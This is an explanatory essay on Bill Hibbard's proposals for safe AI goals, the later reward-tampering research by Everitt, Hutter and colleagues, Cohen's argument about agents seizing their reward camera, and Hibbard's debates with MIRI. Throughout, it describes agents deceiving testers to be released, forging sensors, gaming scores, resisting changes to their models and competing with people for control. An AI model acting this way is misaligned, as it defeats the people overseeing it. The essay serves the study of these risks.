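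Hibbard thought the greatest risk came from the testers, who might be tempted to modify the system to act in the real world on their behalf. In his book, he recommended making the test results public as the best defence. He also argued that the agent would not behave well in the simulation to get released, because its goal concerns only the simulated world.

That argument depends on the agent matching its goal to the right world. The description "John Smith is healthy" fits the simulated Smith, but if the agent's model includes the fact that the agent is in a simulation, the description may also fit the real Smith. An agent that cared about the real Smith could have a reason to mislead its testers. The test is therefore safe only if the agent has already made the kind of match the test should check.

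The display also shares the weaknesses of the agent it tests. To place the icons, the system matches descriptions of people to images and sounds from the simulation. If it used the same recogniser as the agent's goal, it would give a lifelike mannequin the icon of a healthy person, and the health statistics would improve as the mannequins multiplied. Designers could use a separate recogniser or look at the images themselves, but they would still see only what the simulated cameras recorded. They could also miss rare disasters. If a goal leads to catastrophe in one run in 1,000, 100 runs have about a 90 per cent chance of including none.

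The test cannot expose errors in the model either, because the simulated world is the model. If the model treats a monitor's reading as Smith's health, forging the reading makes the simulated Smith healthy. For the same reason, the simulation never produces evidence that the agent should replace its physics with a better theory. An agent could pass every test using a description of the people it serves that works in its present model, then fail to identify them when it learns a better one.

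## How have later theory and AI behaviour tested the designs?

Two later papers by Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues accept Hibbard's argument that an agent with a goal about the world gains nothing by fooling itself, and work out when the argument holds. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) cites *Model-based Utility Functions* throughout and turns its central idea into a short theorem. Everitt and Hutter think the main drawback of Hibbard's approach is that designers have to write the utility function by hand, for an agent whose internal representation of the world may be as hard to read as a neural network.

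The theorem divides each state of the world into the condition of the agent's sensors and everything else, which Everitt and Hutter call the inner state. If utility depends only on the inner state, the value of an action is

V(a) = Σ P(inner state | a) u(inner state)

and the sensors drop out of the calculation. This is why forging John Smith's test result left the agent's utility at 0.8.

The theorem covers far more than Hibbard's two imaginary worlds, but it depends on the condition about the inner state. Sensors are part of the world, so a utility function can take the modelled state as its input and still reward self-delusion. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a function that returns whatever the modelled sensor shows, which would lead an agent to fix its sensor at 1. Hibbard told them privately that his model-based functions were different in spirit from their inner-state functions,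 but they thought a similar argument applied to both.

If a goal almost meets the condition, so that the sensors can change the utility by at most 0.01, the agent gains at most 0.01 by falsifying them. Everitt and Hutter suggest scoring every small patch of the modelled world by the same rule and adding up the scores, so that the patches containing the sensors contribute little to the total. But the agent will still cheat if its alternatives gain it even less. If falsifying two patches adds two points and curing one more patient adds one, it will falsify the patches.

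### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter's own proposal, value reinforcement learning, keeps the reward but has the agent use it as evidence about the true utility function. A human judge, the principal, looks at the state of the world and issues a reward equal to that state's true utility. The agent's sensor may alter this number before the agent receives it. Like Dewey's agent, the agent starts with a pool of possible utility functions. It then rules out those that would have given a different reward from the one it received.

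Everitt and Hutter proved that inferring a utility function from rewards does not by itself make an agent value actions any differently from an ordinary reward maximiser. Once the agent has received a reward of 1 in some state, it rules out every utility function that doesn't assign 1 to that state, so it values the state at 1.

They illustrate this with a chess agent that is unsure whether it should win or lose:

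| Possible utility function | Probability | Neutral position | Lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning is good | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. That reward in a lost position would rule out the first function, so the agent expects to conclude that losing is good. This plan scores 1, while a neutral position scores 0, so the agent deliberately loses even though it initially believed that it should probably win.

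To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter have the agent make two forecasts about every state an action could lead to. It forecasts the reward it will receive, using its model of the world, including its sensors, and the reward it should receive, using its beliefs about the utility functions. The agent may take the action only if both forecasts give each possible reward the same probability.

In the lost position with the fixed sensor, the agent is certain to receive 1, but the probability that the position deserves 1 is only 1/3, so the rule forbids the plan. With an honest sensor, both probabilities are 1/3. The rule then allows the agent to lose, but losing is worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

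Every action the rule permits satisfies a version of Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics, but the agent can still learn from the reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to open the fridge shouldn't change your belief about whether there is milk inside, but looking should.

They tried the rule in a small program with 20 states, which combined five conditions of the world with four settings of the sensor: honest, reversed, stuck at the lowest reward and stuck at the highest. The ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at the highest reward. Under most settings of the program, the rule left the constrained agent only states with an honest sensor. The agents made a single choice and could go straight to any state, so the test checked the mathematics but did not show whether an agent in a complicated world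 could forecast well enough for the rule to work.

The rule can also allow a false sensor. If the two functions in the chess example were equally likely, a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would satisfy the rule, since each reward would still have a probability of one half. The agent would then learn the opposite of the truth from a lost game. It would have no incentive to swap the signals, but Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that this could still happen by accident.

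Hibbard's approach requires designers to describe a goal that the agent can find in its model. Everitt and Hutter's approach instead requires a set of utility functions whose probabilities match the agent's reward forecasts whenever the sensor is accurate. In the toy program, knowing two states in which the sensor was accurate was enough to work out the probabilities of ten functions. It remained an open question how to do this reliably for a real agent and how to extend the theorem from one action to a sequence. Designers should also give very little weight to functions such as "whatever the sensor shows", because no reward, genuine or forged, can ever rule them out.

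Their model barely covers Hibbard's "true error", the modification of people. A teacher who gives a reward of 1 out of fear might count as a faulty sensor, and the rule would then forbid the threat because it makes the reward certain. But the model can't represent a drug that changes what the teacher sincerely wants, because it assumes the principal's utility function never changes.

### Following the arrows

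*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019, final version 2021) points out that Hibbard had shown only for specific cases that model-based utility functions avoid the delusion box. In the paper, Everitt, Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna look for general conditions, thank Hibbard for discussions, and treat his proposal as one of several remedies.

They draw a diagram of what causes what, with arrows running from the agent's actions to states of the world, and from there to its rewards. However intelligent the agent becomes, it can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if a chain of arrows leads from an action to that thing and on to a reward. A diagram can therefore prove that an incentive is absent, but it can't prove that one is present, because an arrow shows only that one thing may affect another.

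One of their examples is a grid in which an agent should push diamonds into a goal area. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can cover parts of its view with fake diamonds, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. An ordinary reward maximiser fills its whole view with fakes and walks to the goal area. Under Hibbard's remedy, the reward depends on where the agent believes the diamonds are. The fakes do not change that belief, because the agent knows it put them there.

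This works partly because the agent can clear its view again, just as the agents in Hibbard's two worlds could turn their switch off. Training a model to predict observations rewards keeping track of the real diamonds only if some later observation could reveal them.

The paper also argues that giving the reward calculation its own camera would be less safe than having it share the agent's. An agent that shares a camera with the reward calculation loses information when it covers the lens. With separate cameras, it could cover the reward calculation's camera and still see through its own, so it would have a stronger incentive to tamper.

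Basing reward on beliefs makes the model that produces those beliefs a new target. Suppose a model represents its confidence in two possible states as two numbers, with (0.9, 0.1) meaning the first state is very likely. After further training, the model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still treated the first number as the probability of the first state would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed.

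An agent that foresees such a change has a reason to prevent it, even if the new model would predict better. The paper offers two solutions. Designers can update the reward function together with the model, so that the function still refers to the same thing. Hibbard had the same aim when he made the agent find its goal afresh in each new model. Alternatively, the agent can plan as if it will always use its present model. It then has no incentive to influence its later model, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

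Hibbard's basic equations describe an agent of the second kind, because it evaluates all its future choices with the model it has now. In the equations he used to prove that an agent keeps its goal, the agent instead considers how changing itself would alter its later choices, so it may have a reason to protect its model as well as its goal.

Combining these results with the earlier ones gives the following picture of an agent whose goal refers to modelled states:

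| What the agent could alter | Does it still have a motive? |
|---|---|
| Its observations | No, if the goal depends only on the world beyond the sensors and the model tells the two apart |
| Its utility function | No, if it judges the future by its present function |
| Its predictive model | Possibly, if it expects a new model to change what it pursues |
| The world, to exploit a badly written goal | Yes |
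| The people whose judgements define the goal | Yes, unless designers put those judgements beyond its influence |

The paper also shows that a reward based on an agent's full history of actions and observations can capture any task that Hibbard's remedy, a reward based on the agent's beliefs, can capture. Beliefs summarise that history, so they cannot contain more information than it does. At the extreme, designers could prevent tampering by rewarding the agent only as long as it follows one exact sequence of steps known to do the job, but they could then program those steps directly. Beliefs have the practical advantage of condensing a long history into something a designer might be able to use.

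For the last row of the table, the paper discusses a remedy that Hibbard did not consider. The agent pursues the goal that people would have given it if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy instead. Like Hibbard's use of people's present values, this prevents the agent from influencing its own goal, but it also allows the goal to change. For example, the goal would change if people would have turned against cars even if the agent had done nothing, but not if they turned against cars only because of the agent's advertising.

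This answers part of the question that Hibbard's later design addressed by setting conditions on the judges, and it does not punish an action merely because people come to rate its results more highly. But the agent must predict a history that never happened. After the agent has worked for a century, the people in that imagined history might have little in common with those actually alive. The agent might also ignore a real correction from its owners if they would not have made it in the harmless history.

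### A box, a camera and a piece of paper

Ring and Orseau had assumed that an agent would become confident that it could tamper, without fully explaining how. In a 2022 article in *AI Magazine*, Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that an advanced agent would learn whether it could by running an experiment. Cohen and Hutter summarised the argument in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation.

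In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's whole experience fits two hypotheses equally well. Its reward could equal the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, which refutes the first hypothesis. From then on, the agent tries to control what the camera sees and to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. Since more energy can always make the camera a little safer, the agent would compete with people for all available energy.

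In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen set out six assumptions behind this conclusion:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out strongly biased towards the hypothesis its designers prefer.
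4. The experiment costs it little.
5. Its actions are varied enough that some course of action would give it control of its reward against human opposition.
6. It can beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

The second and fourth assumptions are most plausible when the agent plans far ahead. Suppose honest work earns 0.7 per step and the test takes one step, during which the agent earns nothing. If the test shows that the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can then get 1 at every step. With 1,000 steps left, the test is worthwhile if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability above about 0.002. With five steps left, the probability has to exceed 0.58. Cohen therefore thinks that agents which care only about the next few rewards could be safe, though he warns that an agent told to maximise reward for an hour might try to break the clock.

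The third assumption fails for an ordinary chess program. "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a hypothesis involving a planet, a computer and people who could be tricked, so the program would never test the alternative. An agent that works in the wider world already has to understand cameras and computers, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity. Designers could try to discourage that hypothesis by using a button to mark some rewards as invalid, but the agent could then adopt the hypothesis that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. Cohen said that enough such complications might favour the intended hypothesis, and that he would like people to investigate this.

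The interviewers also raised a more basic objection, from Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target*, that trained agents need not want reward at all. Training selects behaviour that earned reward, but the agent may never learn that this selection took place. Cohen replied with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. It has to find out during each game what counts as success, so it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it could interfere with that observation. This is a good answer for agents that learn new goals while they work, but a weaker one for a system that settles on a goal in training and never revises it.

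The interviewers also mentioned evolution, which selected people for having descendants without making most of them care about doing so. Cohen considers evolution a slow and clumsy optimiser, guided only by the results of lives people actually live, and it has had no time to adapt human motives to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate such cases and correct the agent's behaviour before they arose.

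Hibbard's agent avoids the argument in its original form, because it has no reward signal whose source it must discover. In Cohen's terms, Hibbard wanted to write the hypothesis about the box into the agent by hand, so that no evidence, such as the piece of paper, could refute it. Cohen told Hear This Idea that he had seen no convincing way to turn a written goal into a program that pursues it as intended, although he did not call it impossible. Fixing the goal by hand is also dangerous if the designers describe the wrong one, because no evidence can then correct it.

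Everitt and Hutter's rule would block the experiment itself, because it forbids an action when the agent's two forecasts of the reward differ. They would differ if the agent held up a piece of paper marked 1, because it would then expect a reward of 1 with a probability unrelated to how good it believed the world to be.

### Winning without playing properly

Some games show the difference between exploiting a badly chosen score and interfering with it. Cohen mentions a program in a boat-racing game that collected items worth points instead of completing the race. The game added up the points correctly and the program did not tamper with it, but the people who set the goal had chosen the wrong thing to count. Model-based utility would not have helped, because an agent with a perfect model of the race would still have neglected it if its goal was to collect items.

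*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* gives a different kind of example, a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set its own score. An agent whose goal was to reach the end of the last level would gain nothing by changing the score, but it might use the same bug to place Mario at the finish, since the levels are also stored in the computer's memory. Whether this is tampering or a very quick win depends on which parts of the game the designers regard as fixed. More generally, the paper says that tampering cannot be identified from the rules of an environment alone, because someone must also specify which part is the scoring process and how the agent may affect it.

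According to the 2021 paper, the reinforcement learners of the time mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously. The paper mentions one possible exception, the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to get more "likes". If that is true, the algorithms raise the count by changing the people who press the button, without tampering with the counter. Hibbard admitted the same error in his happiness proposal.

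Cases like these are poor evidence about whether Hibbard's later designs work, because the programs did not have the kind of goals he proposed. Good behaviour by reward-trained systems would not refute Cohen's argument either, because he expects an advanced agent to avoid any small act of tampering that would get it switched off, and to tamper only when nobody could stop it.

A direct test would need an agent that learns its own model and pursues a goal defined over that model. Neither of the Everitt papers reports one, and in 2021 the second still listed practical, scalable algorithms as an important next step. It does mention a program that has part of what such an agent needs, DeepMind's 2019 system for playing Atari games, chess, Go and shogi, which learns a model and plans with it. That program calculates expected reward from the model's internal state, much as Hibbard's agent calculates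 utility. But it learns the calculation by predicting the rewards it receives from the game, so those rewards still define its goal. To build Hibbard's agent from it, designers would have to replace the predicted reward with a function that finds what they care about among the model's internal numbers.

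## Where did Hibbard and his critics still differ?

By the end of 2012 Hibbard and the Singularity Institute agreed on much of the technical problem, after years of hostility. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) had accused the institute of contempt for the general public and compared arguing with it to arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. The quarrel over smiley faces followed in 2006. In April 2012 Muehlhauser invited Hibbard to a public dialogue, which ran until July.

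That December the institute, soon renamed MIRI, awarded *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* its $1,000 Turing Prize for the best safety paper at the year's conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Hibbard had two safety papers at the conference, but MIRI's *Four Articles Added to Research Page* (2013) and a university notice, Hobson's *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize* (2012), both name this one, which introduced the two-stage agent, as the winner. Hibbard became a research associate of the institute during the conference. According to MIRI, he had written the papers before he joined, and the dialogue with Muehlhauser had partly inspired them.

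The institute also cited his work as an example of how to build a goal. In a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) explain that they have in mind a utility function that "encodes value for states of affairs", rather than a reward maximiser, which might hijack its own reward. They cite Dewey's *Learning What to Value* and Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions*. They endorse only the form of the goal, and their chapter mainly argues that human values are complex and that nobody has yet specified them.

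### What both sides accepted

Hibbard began the dialogue by accepting six statements, including that AGI is likely this century and that making it turn out well will require careful effort. He had asked for one statement to mention "existential and other serious risks", where the draft mentioned only existential risk. Much of the later disagreement was about these other serious risks.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard also agreed that nobody can write down human values accurately, and that a machine whose only goal is the reward it receives has serious problems. Hibbard explained that he had informally used "reinforcement learning" for any agent that maximises discounted future utility. That wider meaning covers the model-based agents of his later papers, so he and his critics may sometimes have been arguing about different things.

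Muehlhauser and Hibbard later wrote *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (2014) together. It argues that testing and formal verification give engineers no foresight because they apply only to particular existing systems, and that researchers should also study whole classes of future agents mathematically. It also endorses Hibbard's model-based utility functions as a remedy for wireheading, provided the agent has some prior knowledge of an environment that involves chance.

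In the 2015 interview with MIRI, Muehlhauser asked Hibbard about the computer scientist Michael Littman's objection that such work is like designing airbags before anyone has thought of cars. Hibbard replied that the first car designers probably knew that fuel burns and that moving bodies get hurt, as they had seen in carriage accidents. He argued that people can similarly predict now that an AI that serves them well will know a lot about them, and that they won't be able to monitor everything it does.

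Muehlhauser was more pessimistic about what the goal should contain. He thought "learn human values and maximize their satisfaction" was too confused to program. He asked whether "human" includes people with heavily augmented brains, whether "values" means the brain's reward signals or some rational integration of what people want, and how to combine different people's preferences. He expected that answering them would require solving large parts of philosophy.

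In the prize paper, Hibbard answers each question with his list of people, simulated judges and formula for combining their ratings. An agent could use these answers even if nobody had settled the philosophical questions. But if the answers were wrong, the agent would pursue the wrong goal with great precision, as Muehlhauser feared.

Muehlhauser also disputed Hibbard's claim that every reasonable person gives extinction the lowest possible utility. He objected that most people think some fates are worse than death, and that some people would prefer a painless end of humanity to continued suffering. Hibbard changed "maximally" negative to "nearly" maximally negative, the wording used in the prize paper. He rejected the second objection, arguing that natural selection has given people ambitions to survive and reproduce.

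Muehlhauser replied that people would also hate many futures in which they survive, such as ones where they are kept in zoos or lobotomised. Hibbard's argument about extinction doesn't cover these futures, so he had to rely on the ratings to exclude them, and therefore on the accuracy of the simulated people.

### An accident, or a machine that serves a few

Hibbard told Muehlhauser that he worried less about an AI that could not learn human values than about one that learned the values of its rich and powerful owners and dominated everyone else for their benefit. He called the first danger technical and the second political. He ends the prize paper with the same concern, writing that the use of AI as a tool in military and economic competition is a greater danger than the unintended behaviour he has been discussing.

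Hibbard held this view before he produced any of his revised designs. His 2003 critique already contained the warning about corporations and governments that he repeated in 2008. He told MIRI in 2015 that ever since his first paper on the subject, in 2001, he had considered the political risks the largest.

Yudkowsky had rejected this in his May 2003 reply to Hibbard, writing that "there is nothing to fight over." He argued that the hard part is giving a machine any chosen values at all, and that anyone who could do that could just as well choose values that represent humanity. He thought people who saw the main issue as who gives the orders would not understand the problem well enough to control their machine, and would destroy the world and themselves by accident. He found it hard to believe that anyone who did understand the problem would use that knowledge for something so "small and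 mean".

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when nobody can reliably give a machine a goal, because a badly built profit maximiser would endanger its shareholders too. It weakens as methods of learning values improve. In Hibbard's two-stage design, the designers supply the list of people, and the mathematics would work just as well if they listed only twelve company directors. The extra weight on low ratings would then protect the least satisfied director, and everyone else would matter only as far as the directors cared about them. If Hibbard's revision worked technically, it would therefore make the political danger he feared more realistic.

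Yudkowsky trusted the motives of people who understand the problem. Hibbard had already argued, in the critique Yudkowsky was answering, that researchers' motives would not determine the outcome, because wealthy organisations would hire them or buy their work, and governments might seize it.

The design also requires its surrogates to talk with each person for long enough to provide material for an accurate model. Hibbard considered this kind of conversation dangerous, and warned in 2015 that the owners of large AI servers could use it to manipulate society through the electronic companions that people will carry. In the prize paper, he admits that the two-stage architecture is "intrusive and manipulative", but argues that any superhuman AI is likely to be so and that what matters is whether the AI's utility function is democratic.

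Muehlhauser took the political danger more seriously than Yudkowsky had. He called it a very hard problem and was unsure whether it was harder than the technical one. But he was just as worried about well-meaning designers who underestimated unintended consequences. He argued that billions of possible goals would lead a superintelligence to cause human extinction. He compared getting the first superintelligence to serve human values to making the first atomic bomb "explode in the shape of an elephant".

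A commenter on the Muehlhauser and Hibbard dialogue argued that an AI serving an exclusive club would not be so bad. Even if it devoted only 0.001 per cent of its resources to what everyone else wanted, the result would be 100,000 times worse than with a fair AI, a difference the commenter considered negligible compared with the harm from an unfriendly AI. This argument assumes that the club's members care at least a little about outsiders, which Hibbard's point about hatred between groups makes doubtful.

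Hibbard admitted to MIRI that his book's technical chapters are only weakly connected to its chapter on politics. In the political chapter, he suggests that the agent could give some people's values more weight, for example to reward those who develop AI. If 1,000 developers each counted a million times as much as anyone else in a world of eight billion people, they would have about a ninth of the total weight. The formula doesn't limit how much weight a person can have, so any limit would have to be set by a political decision.

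### Statistical learning or proof

Hibbard's preference for learning also dates from before 2008. In his 2003 critique he argued that the institute's account of intelligence relied on Bayesian reasoning, which updates probabilities as evidence arrives. He said intelligence also requires experience and reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky replied that reinforcement learning emerges from Bayesian reasoning. Hibbard's later mathematics combines the two. The agent uses Bayes' theorem to choose its model and then uses the model to maximise utility.

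The disagreement about proof lasted longer. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) discussed the institute's plan to build an AI and prove mathematically that its main goal would never change. He found the idea interesting but objected that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system contains true statements it cannot prove.

This objection is weak, because the theorem does not show that the statement the institute wanted to prove cannot be proved. Designers could also build only machines for which they had found a proof. Hibbard later gave a better reason for doubting proofs. A real machine that learns and approximates does not meet the conditions of his own proof that an agent keeps its goal.

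In 2015 Hibbard also told MIRI that the success of DeepMind's Atari player, IBM's Watson and a captcha-solving program by the company Vicarious had increased his confidence in statistical learning for both capability and safety. These systems were good evidence of capability, but little evidence that a statistical learner would be safe, because none of them had to learn human values or had the power to change the people who held those values.

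In the exchanges with Hibbard, Yudkowsky, of the institute, wanted a theory of friendliness stated entirely in terms of things that physically exist, the machine's sensory information and computations it knows how to perform. He admitted in 2003 that he did not have one. Muehlhauser, also of the institute, argued that no existing AI architecture could be made friendly, so training one on more data would not solve the problem. Neither emphasised proof, although critics often described the institute's position as a demand for it. Goertzel (2010), an AI researcher who rejected the position, summarised it in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* as the claim that an advanced AI without "a provably Friendly architecture" would probably be disastrous.

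MIRI (2014) added an engineering reason for caution. Adaptive AI often behaves unexpectedly, and MIRI quoted researchers who thought that fully testing complex autonomous systems was becoming impossible. This counts against the statistical confidence Hibbard relied on, but it does not show that proof would be easier, since complexity also makes these programs hard to verify.

### A public movement or a few experts

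Hibbard and Muehlhauser both wanted more safety research, but differed on what else would help. Muehlhauser suggested persuading a few leading AI researchers of the dangers, which might delay key discoveries by years or decades. He cited precedents including Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. He doubted that the public could make wise decisions about such a complicated subject, but added that experts might do no better.

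Hibbard thought nobody could slow AI down, because businesses, investors, politicians and armies all wanted what it offered. He hoped for a public movement like those for civil rights, consumer safety and arms control. He also argued that even if researchers discovered how to build safe AI, making everyone use the design would be a political problem. This applies to his own designs too, because serving everyone would make an AI harder to build, and the mathematics gives a company no reason to do the extra work.

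Hibbard had already called for regulation in 2003, and Yudkowsky had challenged him to name one specific, enforceable rule that would help. Hibbard drafted one on 29 May. It required any machine that learned and could perform at least N operations per second to have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value. Experts in human behaviour would have to train the machine to recognise happiness. He guessed that N might be 10¹⁵. In one version, government inspectors would join each licensed design team, and the designers would have to convince them that the machine complied.

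Yudkowsky was replying to this draft rule when he made his remark about euphoria drugs and tiny mannequins. Hibbard expected professionals to refine the rule, but as drafted it would have legally required the goal that he described as an error in 2012. Hibbard himself could not tell at the time whether such a design was safe, which supports Yudkowsky's doubt that officials could do so by examining an AI's design.

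Hibbard's later proposals depended less on lawmakers knowing the right goal. In 2015 he told MIRI that developers should make their designs and test results public, and that an informed public might demand limits on how companies exploit people's close relationships with AI. *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a list of his work, includes an October 2015 article on transparency, a 2016 petition and a 2017 response to a set of AI principles. In 2019 he called for mandatory standards and said that voluntary ethics codes were partly meant to replace them. His 2003 rule would have enforced the error in his happiness proposal, while a transparency rule could have helped outsiders find it. But some critics objected in 2016 that publishing designs would also help careless or malicious people build dangerous AI.

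Hibbard recognised that regulation might fail. He told MIRI that the US banking law of 1933 was 37 pages long and its 2010 counterpart was 848, partly because regulated companies had employed lawyers to protect their interests. With AI, the lawyers would have the help of the systems being regulated. He accepted that laws for companies are as ambiguous as the rules he had rejected for machines. His main safeguard was a public that understood the issue and defended its own interests.

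Much of this disagreement depends on how quickly AI would improve. In May 2003 Goertzel suggested on the list that the key division was between people who thought a "hard takeoff", in which one AI rapidly improves itself, was reasonably likely and people who expected gradual progress. Yudkowsky was worried about a hard takeoff, and he told Hibbard that month that he might treat slower systems as "ordinary politics". He thought that in a hard takeoff the competence of one group of researchers could decide everything, and that no guidelines could make a project safe if its researchers did not understand the problem deeply enough to have written them. Hibbard generally deferred to Kurzweil's forecasts, and in 2015 he considered the possibility of human-level AI by 2029 and very capable, dangerous systems by 2045, which would leave 16 years for laws and public opinion to respond.

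Even if takeoff were rapid, a small expert group would still be subject to politics before it happened. In his 2005 critique, Hibbard doubted that the institute could build advanced AI before Google, IBM or the US Department of Defense. If it did, he expected the government to take over the project. He cited George Davida, a Wisconsin professor who applied for a patent on his encryption work in 1977. The government then suppressed the work under threat of prison. If the institute's own system created no superintelligence because it concluded that it could not reliably work out what humanity wanted, a less careful group could still build one.
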